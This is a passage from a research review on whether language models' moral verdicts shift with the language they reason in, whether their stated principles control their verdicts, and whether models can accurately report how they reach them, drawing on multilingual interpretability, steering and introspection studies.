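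The researchers tested whether verdicts flip less often when the English and Chinese rationales are more similar. Across all pairs that differed only in reasoning language, 19.3% of verdicts flipped. The rate was 14.5% in the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, and only 2.9% among pairs whose reasoning and final explanation were both in the most similar quarter. The researchers infer that part of the effect comes from the content of the reasoning and the rest from something later, when the model produces its answer.

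The drop to 2.9% is less informative than it looks because the models gave their verdicts before explaining them. Two explanations of why a narrator was wrong will resemble each other more than one that blames her and one that defends her, so the similarity may result from the matching verdicts. The fall from 19.3% to 14.5% is better evidence because that reasoning came before the verdict, but it is modest. Even there, reasoning that already leans towards "not wrong" will differ from reasoning that leans towards "wrong".

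### Whether other languages show the same thing

English and Chinese may be an unusually favourable pair for the view that language changes only a model's severity. Farid and colleagues analysed moral words and found the same pattern in English, Chinese and Russian. Words about care and fairness predicted that models would permit an action, while words about loyalty, authority and purity predicted that they would not.

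The other three languages differed from this profile. In Spanish, fairness predicted less permission (−0.58) and authority predicted more (+0.93). These figures come from translated word lists, so they may not reflect the models' priorities. If they do, some priorities reverse between English and Spanish, which no change of threshold can explain.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found more stability across languages when they compared the lessons drawn from stories rather than verdicts. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different languages, and translated each summary into all 14 languages. For each summary in each language, three people wrote down the lesson of the story, and so did several models. The lessons from GPT-4o and Gemini varied less between languages than people's did and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values,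 even though the researchers had told the models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

This is some evidence that a model's values stay the same when the language changes. But lessons such as "the pursuit of truth requires courage" are nearly as vague as the principles on a questionnaire, and a model could repeat them in every language while weighing truth and courage differently in a real dilemma. People's lessons didn't depend much on language either, since those written by two people in the same language were only very slightly more similar than those written by two people in different languages.

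### What might happen inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each updating long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Recent interpretability research, which studies these numbers, suggests how a model could have the same priorities in every language but reach different verdicts.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They then trained a second network to break down each layer's work into features, which are patterns that become active for particular kinds of text. For each feature, they calculated the share p_l of its activity that occurred in each language l, and from this a score:

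H = −Σ p_l log p_l,

scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1. One that is active only in Arabic scores 0, and one split evenly between Arabic and French scores about 0.43.

The scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, whether English made up 90% of the training text or none of it. The models seem to convert text from each language into partly shared representations, then back into a particular language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off the late features for one language and turned on those for another, words in the second language became much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustment.

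A second method tests whether languages share concepts inside the model. In *When Meanings Meet* (2026), researchers take the internal numbers for one concept, such as a mill, from prompts in several languages and insert them while the model translates a different word into French. If the model then produces the French word for "mill", the inserted numbers carried the concept without changing the output language. The researchers found that such shared concepts appear early in pretraining.

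These results suggest that the middle layers might weigh the woman's hardship against the parents' loyalty in much the same way for every language, while the late layers turn the result into words and favour "wrong" or "not wrong" by an amount that depends on the language. This would fit the severity view. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026), a study of harmful requests, found that features related to harm were most widely shared between languages in the middle layers but strongest in the late ones.

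None of these studies traced an ordinary moral verdict, and the division may not be so neat. A reasoning model writes hundreds of words before its verdict, and each word goes back in at the first layer. If the late layers produce a Chinese word that makes the parents' demand sound prudent, the middle layers will process that word at every later step. A language-specific choice of words can therefore change how the model weighs the case as well as how it reports the result.

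The shared representations may not be neutral either. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 otherwise similar small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts fell between pairs of opposites, for example whether "wedding dress" was nearer to red or to white. Adding a second language moved the English concepts more than retraining an English-only model from a different random start did, and on average the differences were largest in the middle layers.

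The comparison uses different models, so it doesn't show that one model represents a wedding dress differently in English and Chinese. But if Chinese text changes where a model places "duty" or "family" in a representation space shared by both languages, that change could also affect its English verdicts. Comparing the model's English and Chinese verdicts wouldn't reveal that influence.

Researchers also disagree about which layers are most alike across languages. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that colour concepts matched best in the earliest layers and diverged later, by different amounts in different models. Researchers may disagree partly because they compare different things. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) points out that each layer carries forward language-specific information from earlier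 layers, which partly hides similarities across languages. When the researchers looked only at what each layer added, the middle layers were more similar across languages.

Many models don't reason in the user's language unless told to. *Language Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models mostly think in English or Chinese, whatever the input language. Someone who describes the paternity case in Hindi may therefore get a verdict that the model reached by reasoning in English. For such users, the half of the Li study on the effect of input language may be more relevant.

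### How to tell a threshold from a change of priorities

The best way to separate the two is to ask for comparisons instead of verdicts. Suppose a model has to say which of two acts, A and B, is worse. The difference in their log-odds is

(β₀ + Σ β_d · s_d,A) − (β₀ + Σ β_d · s_d,B) = Σ β_d · (s_d,A − s_d,B).

The intercept cancels out in these comparisons, so a model that has only become more lenient will still rank cases in the same order. Some rankings will reverse if its priorities have changed. For example, if it rates the paternity test as worse than breaking a promise to a cousin when asked in English, but rates the broken promise as worse when asked in Chinese, a higher threshold can't be the reason.

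Researchers could also make cases gradually worse and record when the model starts to condemn. If a case involves only one concern, the model is equally likely to condemn or not when s = −β₀/β. With an intercept of −0.9, a weight of 0.9 on harm and a weight of 0.5 on disloyalty, it starts to condemn at a harm level of 1.0 or a disloyalty level of 1.8. If the intercept falls to −1.8, both levels double, to 2.0 and 3.6. If only the weight on harm halves, the harm level doubles but the disloyalty level stays at 1.8. So a model that tolerates more harm in Chinese, but no more disloyalty, has different priorities in that language.

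Both tests need a way to change the reasoning language without giving the model a new identity. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by translating the words "Okay, the user is asking" into the target language and inserting them at the start of the model's reasoning, while the question stays in English. The model tends to continue reasoning in that language, and the method doesn't assign it a nationality.

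A graded measure from inside the model would also help, because it wouldn't depend on how readily the model says "wrong". *Value Entanglement* (2026) found a direction in models' internal numbers that tracks moral value, and the positions of 464 scenarios along it correlated with people's ratings. Researchers could place the same cases along this direction in English and in Chinese. If the order matches but the model starts to condemn at a different point, that would support the severity view. If the order differs more between the languages than between two English wordings, the model is weighing or perceiving the cases differently. Only steering experiments could show whether the direction affects the verdict.

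## Whether a stated principle controls the verdict

Suppose a model states that nobody should have to prove they deserve a relative's help. That principle could control its verdict on the paternity test in three senses: prediction, intervention and correction. In the first sense, someone who has read the principle can predict that the model will condemn the parents. In the second, changing the principle to its opposite would make the model excuse them. In the third, a model that has excused the parents changes its verdict, or explains why the case is an exception, when someone points out the conflict.

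A principle can control a model's verdicts in one of these senses but not in the others. If a model learned its principle and its verdicts from the same websites, the principle may predict the verdicts even though changing the principle would not change them. Another model may apply any principle the user supplies but have no settled principle of its own, so its verdicts change with the supplied principle but cannot be predicted from one it already holds. A model that gives in to all criticism will revise its verdicts even when the critic is wrong.

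Most of the evidence is about prediction, and nearly all of that comes from tests in a single language.

### How well stated values predict choices

*Knowing But Not Doing* introduces VALACT-15K, a dataset for comparing what models say they value with what they choose. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts from people seeking advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, two language models wrote actions that express each of ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and benevolence. The researchers arranged the actions into 15,000 four-option questions.

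In one post, a mother complains that her son's father will take the boy to his new partner's house without consulting her. The model can advise her to insist on being consulted, to propose a meeting about their agreement, to focus on how much fun the boy will have, or to remind the father of the family traditions they agreed to uphold.

Ten models answered these questions, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. They also rated how closely each of 40 short descriptions of people's values matched their own. Each model therefore had ten scores for its stated values and ten for how often it chose the matching actions. The average correlation between the two sets was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 Americans who completed the questionnaire and a sample of the scenarios. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in choices that stated values account for,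 which is about 10% for the models and 17% for the people.

The questionnaire scores varied more with the wording of the instructions than the choices did. Across five versions, the typical variation was 9.3% of the average score for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the choices. But noise probably doesn't explain most of the weak relationship between the two. The researchers averaged over the five versions, which reduces noise, and most models' questionnaire profiles correlated with one another above 0.85, which wouldn't happen if the answers were mostly random.

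The options may be a bigger problem. The choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00, and the human participants' average choices correlated with the models' at 0.99, although individual people differed widely. The choices probably agree so closely because the actions written for some values are better advice than others. Proposing a meeting with the boy's father is sensible whatever the mother values, while a reminder about family traditions would be an odd response to a dispute over a bouncy castle. Even a model that sincerely put tradition first might recommend the meeting. The low correlation may therefore partly reflect how the actions were written.

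The researchers also gave the models a Chinese version of the questionnaire, which produced nearly the same profiles, but the scenarios were only in English. VALACT-15K therefore doesn't show whether language widens the gap between stated values and choices, but it does provide a baseline for studies that translate the scenarios. Suppose a model's English questionnaire answers correlate with its English choices at 0.32 and with its Chinese choices at 0.30. Almost all of the gap was there before the language changed. Without the English figure, the 0.30 could look like a sign that the model's principles lose their influence in Chinese.

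A small difference of this kind would be hard to detect with only ten values. For a single model, a correlation between ten pairs of scores has to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Averaging over ten models helps less than usual because the models answer so similarly.

### Other tests of prediction

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, found an even weaker link. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 68 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as an athlete who takes a shortcut to win a marathon. They ran each model up to 200 times and checked whether its questionnaire answers predicted how harshly it rated the wrongdoing. The answers explained at most about 10% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 17% to 38% in a study of people.

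However, this comparison treats repeated runs of one model as if they were different people. People differ in their values, so those who care more about loyalty can judge disloyalty more harshly, but runs of the same model differ mostly by chance. When the questionnaire came first, Claude gave the same answer to each item in every run, so its answers couldn't explain any variation in its ratings. A perfectly principled model that always gave fairness the top score and always condemned cheating would also score zero on this test.

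In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared models' statements and actions across 56 values. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to create settings such as health care in Nigeria, and asked models whether they agreed with each value in each setting. The models then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, had an average score of 0.564 on a scale from 0 to 1.

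GPT-4o-mini's statement conflicted with its action in only 15% of the 7,392 combinations of value and setting. Its score is much lower than this would suggest because it excludes cases where the model both endorsed a value and chose the matching action, which were the large majority. One reason to exclude them is that a model that approves of almost everything will produce many such matches whether or not its values guide its actions.

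The match was often worse for countries in Africa and Asia. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. The prompts named different countries but were all in the same language, so the result suggests that the social setting can worsen the match, but it doesn't show whether language can too.

In *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), models answered 23 general questions about principles and then made specific choices related to each. The probability of following a given principle differed between the general question and the specific choices by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But some of the pairs barely test a principle. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. The model then plays Peter, who must choose between a very attractive woman and one who earns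 more. A model that says people care more about looks can pick the higher earner without contradicting itself, because its answer was about people in general.

Forcing models to choose between abstract values can also widen the measured gap between their stated values and their choices, as Mahajan and colleagues found with 24 models. When models could decline to choose, the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's stated ranking and its choices in dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. More capable models also showed a closer match between statements and choices, but only when they could decline.

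A principle can't predict a model's verdicts well if the model contradicts itself when applying it. Nokhiz and colleagues report a 78% contradiction rate for their worst combination, but that is seven of only nine pairs of answers, all about one scenario in which you tell your dying mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. The study had only four scenarios, and across them 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. The rate was 25% for questions framed in terms of duty, 19% for outcomes and 8% for character.

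Not all of these conflicts are contradictions. In one answer about the mother, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her. Nokhiz and colleagues treat these answers as inconsistent because they aren't equivalent, but a person could easily believe both. The models never stated a principle of their own. The questions hinted at a theory without naming it, so the study tests whether a model responds consistently to such hints, not whether its stated principles predict its verdicts.

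### Putting a principle in the prompt

To test whether a stated principle controls the verdict, researchers have to change the principle and keep the case the same. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024) did this early on, in English and six other languages, in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*. They gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 four dilemmas, each with an ethical policy that ranked one of two values above the other, and instructed the models to resolve the dilemma strictly according to the policy.

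The policies had three levels of detail. The most general put loyalty above impartiality, a more specific one put loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality, and the most specific put a researcher's loyalty to her friend Aisha above the norms of scientific publishing. Every policy had an opposite, for a total of 18 policies per dilemma. The researchers translated everything with Google Translate and counted how often the model gave the verdict the policy required.

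Because of the opposite policies, a model that ignores them and always gives the same verdict will be right half the time. A more useful measure is how much the verdict changes when the policy is reversed. Call the two possible verdicts A and B, and let G be the probability of A under a policy that requires A, minus the probability of A under the opposite policy. If the model always picks A or B, and its average accuracy is a, then

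G = 2a − 1.

G is 1 if the policy completely controls the verdict and 0 if it makes no difference. The next table shows G for GPT-4's results. The true values of G may be slightly higher, because the models could also answer "can't decide", which counted as a mistake.

| Language | GPT-4's accuracy | G |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 88.4% | 0.77 |
| Russian | 87.2% | 0.74 |
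| Arabic | 79.4% | 0.59 |
| Swahili | 71.5% | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 69.9% | 0.40 |
| Hindi | 62.7% | 0.25 |

The same policy therefore had over three times as much influence on GPT-4's verdicts in English as in Hindi. The other two models responded less to the policies even in English, where G was 0.56 for Llama 2 and 0.18 for ChatGPT. In Hindi, G was close to zero for both.

A model can fail this test by sticking to its own view or by misunderstanding the task. Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by first recording each model's usual verdict without a policy. They define bias as how often the model keeps that verdict when the policy requires the other one, and confusion as how often it abandons that verdict even though the policy supports it. High bias would fit the disconnection view, on which a principle has little control over verdicts. High confusion suggests that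 the model misunderstood the dilemma, the policy or both. ChatGPT had the most bias and Llama 2 the most confusion, while GPT-4 had the least of each.

The policy and the dilemma were always in the same language, so we can't tell which of them caused the trouble in Hindi. Pairing an English policy with a Hindi dilemma, and the reverse, could settle this. More specific policies didn't reliably help. In English, GPT-4 followed the two more specific kinds of policy 96% of the time and the most general kind 88% of the time. In Chinese, it followed the most specific kind least often (62%) and the middle kind most often (80%). These models are also several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models follow principles in Hindi or Chinese.

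A later paper, *Knowing But Not Doing*, supplied a value by asking four models to play someone who held it. The models chose the action that matched the value almost as often as they identified it when simply asked which action matched. Their accuracy at identifying it averaged 88.7%, and the largest average drop for any model when playing the role was 3.9 points, so they still chose the matching action about 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A value in the prompt can therefore strongly control a model's choices, even though the values the same models report on a questionnaire barely predict what they choose.

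A long list of values works less well. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of 16 values as a system prompt, a standing instruction for the whole conversation. They then checked whether the model's choices in dilemmas matched the ranking better than before. A few models improved, but many got worse, including all the Claude models. In earlier research they cite, a similar method improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

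The difference may come from how far each instruction determines the answer. "Answer as someone who values tradition" points to one of four options. With a ranking of 16 values, the model still has to work out which values a dilemma involves and how strongly. A value ranked fifth may matter more than one ranked second if the dilemma affects it far more.

Models may also repeat a principle without using it. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, ran more than 600 simulated group conversations in Japanese and English. In each, ten copies of a model talked while an automated facilitator applied increasing social pressure. Some instructions contained no ethical rules, some gave rules alone, some gave rules with reasons, and some described a virtuous character. GPT-4o mini repeated the wording of its instructions more closely than the other three models in most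 conditions, yet it used the fewest phrases that suggest deliberation, such as "from her perspective" or "another option would be". Across the 24 combinations of model, instruction and language, repeating the instructions did not correlate significantly with deliberation or consistency.

This is weak evidence about verdicts, because Fukui counted keywords and did not check what the models decided. With only 24 combinations, the study could also miss a moderate relationship. The study does show that the effect of an instruction can depend on both the model and the language. In Japanese, rules without reasons widened the gap between what Llama 3.3 70B wrote in private and what it said to the group, and adding reasons narrowed it. Neither effect was clear in English, and none of the other three models showed the full pattern in either language.

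All of these experiments test how well a model follows a principle that someone else gives it. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model may put loyalty first in one conversation and impartiality first in the next because its prompts differ. That wouldn't show that the principles a model states when it is given none have the same influence on its verdicts.

### Changing the numbers inside the model

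Researchers can also change a model's choices without giving it an instruction. *Same Values, Different Languages?* does this with twelve values that it calls Chinese Social Values, including patriotism, the rule of law and integrity. Its dataset, C-Voices, has 14,400 dilemmas in each of six languages. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds a value and another that sacrifices it, usually for short-term or personal gain. In one, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to build tourist resorts that could damage wildlife habitats.

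For each value, the researchers averaged the model's internal numbers in each layer over the actions that upheld the value and over the actions that sacrificed it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. While the model considered a new dilemma, they adjusted its numbers, h, to

h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. They did this only in the half of the layers where the two kinds of action differed most, and only when the model's numbers already pointed somewhat in the direction of v.

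The adjustment made Qwen3-8B more likely to choose the action that upheld the value, by an average of 5.6 percentage points in Chinese, 7.3 in English, 7.9 in Russian and 9.3 in Japanese. In a separate test, directions calculated from Chinese text also raised the models' support for these values in five other languages, so the representations behind such choices must overlap between languages to some extent.

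However, this doesn't show that a stated principle causes the verdict. The researchers calculated the directions from descriptions of actions and never measured or changed what the model says about its principles. Something inside the model may influence both its statements and its choices. Changing that would change the choices even if the statements had no effect on them.

The direction may also not represent the value it is named after. The other action usually serves short-term or personal gain, so the direction for integrity might represent unselfishness, or what most people would approve of. The same adjustments made a model's free-form answers to a Chinese safety test less harmful. The model might have given more weight to equality or the rule of law, but a general push towards approved behaviour would have the same effect.

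The researchers could also test this by asking the adjusted model about its principles. If it chose integrity more often but rated integrity no higher than before, that would suggest its choices can change while its stated principles stay the same. If both changed, we still wouldn't know whether the stated principle itself influenced the choices.

### Whether a model corrects a verdict that breaks its principle

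To test whether a model corrects itself, a researcher would show it a principle it has stated and a verdict it has given that conflicts with that principle. Suppose the model has stated that help for relatives should never depend on proof, but has then excused the parents. Changing the verdict, giving up the principle or explaining why this case is different could each be reasonable. If the model did not address the conflict or denied that there was one, the principle would have little control over the verdict.

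Correction is hard to distinguish from sycophancy, so the researcher should also accuse the model of contradictions that don't exist. If it changes its verdict in 70% of real conflicts and 65% of invented ones, it is mostly giving in to the user. If the figures are 70% and 10%, it is probably checking the verdict against the principle. The researcher should also test whether the model applies the corrected judgment to a similar case later in the conversation.

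*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows that there are many conflicting verdicts to use in such a test. A small Gemma 4 model judged everyday disputes told from each side in turn, and in about 45% of them it sided with the narrator both times. In the paternity case, that would mean telling the parents that their demand was fair and the girlfriend that it was unfair. A researcher could then show the model both answers and ask which is right.

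When no one points out a conflict, a model that can see its earlier answers doesn't necessarily apply the principle it stated. Nunes and colleagues kept the questionnaire and the descriptions of wrongdoing in one conversation. GPT-4's answers depended on which came first, but its questionnaire answers still explained little of the variation in its ratings. Gu and colleagues say models often try to stay consistent when the general question and the specific choice are in the same chat, so they used separate chats, but they didn't measure the effect.

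### Training on written principles

Developers can also try to build principles into a model during training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution explains why Claude should act in certain ways rather than just listing rules.

What a model learns from a document of moral principles depends on how the developer uses it. If training rewards correct answers to questions about the document, the model may learn to recite it. If training rewards good conduct in particular cases without mentioning the principles, the model may learn to act well but be unable to say why. If the examples state a principle and then reach the verdict it supports, the model could learn both, and how they are connected. But it could also learn to produce a principle and a verdict that usually go together, without using the principle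 to reach the verdict.

If most of the training examples of conduct are in English, while general remarks about fairness appear in every language, the model might state the principle in every language but follow it more reliably in English. Its verdicts would then differ between languages while its stated principles stayed the same, even if the developer had intended to teach conduct.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues provide some evidence about the effects of training on principled argument. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. They told the Gemma model to argue each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The model compared its arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it judged better.

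After the training, the model sounded more principled, writing "must" and "should" more often and giving more direct advice. Reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts on difficult cases, down from 14.3%. But a more serious inconsistency barely changed. The model sided with both narrators in 44.0% of the disputes, compared with 45.3% before. It also accepted the assumptions in users' questions slightly more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

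The researchers had assigned the ethical perspectives, so this didn't test whether the model acts on its own principles. The reward also depended on the quality of the argument, not on whether the verdict was right. A developer who rewarded consistent verdicts across both sides of a dispute might get a better result.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The best test would be to change a principle that the model states as its own and check whether its verdicts change to match in both languages. A researcher could train two copies of the same model, one to endorse the principle that help for relatives should never depend on proof and the other to endorse the opposite. The training texts would contain only general discussion in English, with no cases or verdicts. A third copy, trained on an unrelated topic, would show how much extra training alone changes the verdicts.

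The researcher would first check that each copy now states its new principle in Chinese as well as in English. If it doesn't, its Chinese verdicts can't test the principle. Both copies would then judge many parallel cases, each in several wordings and in a new conversation that doesn't mention the principle. The measure is G again, this time the difference between how often the two copies condemn. Here are three possible results, with invented numbers:

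| Result | English: endorses / rejects the principle | Chinese: endorses / rejects the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Little control in either language | 62% / 58% | 42% / 38% |
| Similar control, but more lenient in Chinese | 80% / 30% | 60% / 14% |
| Control only in English | 80% / 30% | 42% / 38% |

Knowing only that the model condemns more people in English than in Chinese would not be enough to tell the three apart. The first would support the disconnection view. The second would fit the severity view, because the principle changes the verdicts by about the same amount in each language and only the overall harshness differs. In the third, the model states the principle in both languages but applies it in only one.

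A researcher could also use the same copies to test whether people can predict each copy's verdicts from its stated principle. The researcher could then show each copy the verdicts that break its principle, along with some that are falsely said to break it, and compare how often it changes its answer in each case.

Even a large G would not prove that the stated principle controls the verdict, because training a model to endorse a principle might change something deeper that influences its statements and its verdicts separately. To check this, the researcher could have the original model write down its principle before judging a case, replace that sentence with its opposite, and let the model continue without telling it to follow the new sentence. If the verdict usually changes too, the written principle has some influence of its own. If the trained copies give different verdicts but editing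 the sentence makes no difference, the cause is more likely to be something inside the model that the sentence reflects.

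## Whether a model can report how it reaches its verdicts

Suppose a model excuses the parents in Chinese and explains that it weighed fairness to the woman against the harm that a mistake about paternity could do to the family. This may be an accurate account of how it reached its verdict, but it could also be a guess based on training text, the same kind of guess the model could make about a rival company's chatbot.

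### True self-descriptions and introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, argues that a model's description of itself can be accurate without being introspective. In Lindsey's example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) only because its training taught it to. To count as introspection, the description must also depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. This dependence must be internal to the model. A model isn't introspecting if it rereads its own answer and infers what it must have been thinking, because a reader could do the same.

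Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing your own mind that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger: you can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a measurement. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI, in which a system introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who reads a thermometer and correctly announces that he has a fever isn't introspecting, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

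By this standard, "avoiding harm matters most to me" is an introspective report only if the model has better grounds for it than an outsider who has studied its verdicts.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to answer questions about its own hypothetical replies, such as whether its reply to a prompt would be an even number or what its second character would be. They also trained a different model on the same kind and number of facts about the first one. If both models rely only on these examples, the first should have no consistent advantage on new questions. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

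| Model whose replies are the target | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without telling it anything about the new behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new replies 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time.

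Most of these questions had nothing to do with values. Some asked whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking or short-sighted option, but the headline figures average these with questions about characters and numbers. The advantage also had limits. Models predicted features of their longer replies, such as the tone of a film review, no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama itself (76.5% against 74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" A verdict on the paternity case is more like these failures than the successes, because the model reaches it after hundreds of words of reasoning and the user can influence it.

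Song and colleagues found that four models had no privileged access to their own temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's. But temperature acts on the network's output from outside, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model can report its moral priorities.

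An earlier study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), compared models' explicit judgments about language with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. According to the summary in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), 21 models showed no sign of privileged access, and the matches between judgments and probabilities came from general similarity between models.

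### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A model could predict whether its answer will be an even number by silently working out the answer and checking, yet be unable to explain why it gives that answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models how heavily they weighed each consideration.

They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in ceiling height, floor area and three other attributes. Each attribute i had a random weight ω_i between −100 and 100, and the character always picked the option with the higher total

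Σ ω_i · a_i,

where a_i is the option's score on that attribute. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from 50 of each character's choices but never saw the weights.

The researchers then used logistic regression, as Li and colleagues did for moral verdicts, to estimate the weights behind the models' new choices. They compared these with the weights the models reported in separate conversations. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, could hardly guess them (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense doesn't explain the result. Training the models on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised GPT-4o's correlation for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71.

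These were consumer choices on behalf of fictional characters, and the study had no outside model for comparison. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected, since learning to choose by certain weights may also dispose a model to state them. But the method would suit moral verdicts well. A researcher could train a model on English verdicts that give random weights to care, loyalty and authority, then check whether it reports those weights correctly in Chinese and whether its Chinese verdicts still follow them.

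A report may also be accurate without being based on the quantity it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report internal quantities, such as the activity of one of their own artificial neurons. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activity with another value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to base their reports on something that was usually correlated with the neuron's activity.

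When Tang and colleagues included such replacements in the training, the reports matched the neuron's activity much more closely. All the training text was English, but the benefit was larger on Bengali text, where reports were less accurate, than on English Wikipedia. A similar problem could affect moral self-reports, although a neuron's activity isn't a value. If a model's account of its priorities relies on clues that match its verdicts in English, it could be right in English and wrong in Chinese.

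### Noticing changes inside the model

Lindsey intervened more directly. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a word, such as "dust" or "poetry", and added it to a Claude model's activity while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one.

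The model did best with abstract nouns, including "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition". But a model could notice that the concept of justice is unusually active without knowing how much justice counts in a verdict. Lindsey also warns that the models may have made up many of the details in their reports, such as how the injected thought felt.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that success in this test doesn't require introspection, because a model may only notice that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, but they also often reported an injected thought in these trials. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the text instead, they couldn't reliably tell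 the two kinds of manipulation apart.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which might do better. But they want more than privileged access. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network exceeded a limit. The program would have access to a state that outsiders can't see, but it wouldn't represent that state as its own. They think that showing a model does so would require evidence about its internal organisation as well as its answers. This stricter requirement matters less to a user who wants to know what influenced a verdict, because a reliable report would be useful however the model produced it.

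### Experiments with moral material

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment that used moral sentences, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The original researchers had sorted the sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, shown the model some examples and asked it to sort new sentences the same way. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could detect its own activity. But the groups largely matched the difference between right and wrong conduct, which is clear from the sentences themselves. When Singh and colleagues removed this match by shuffling the labels used to define the groups, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the larger group. Similarly, a model's explanation that "the harm to the woman decided it" may be based on the harm in the story rather than on that harm's effect on the verdict.

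Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to forecast their own choices in 196 ethical dilemmas. Each model first reasoned through a dilemma ten times, which gave the probabilities p of its two possible choices. It then forecast its choice without reasoning, and separately made the choice without reasoning. The researchers measured the distance from p to another set of probabilities q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

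D(p, q) = Σ p · log(p/q),

which is zero when the two match. If a model chooses the first action 80% of the time after reasoning, a forecast of 70% has a divergence of about 0.03, and an immediate choice split 50–50 has one of about 0.19.

GPT-5.2's forecasts matched its reasoned choices much more closely than its immediate choices did. This could be self-knowledge, but asking for a forecast may also make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in Qwen3-32B, whose attention was spread over more of the text when it made a forecast.

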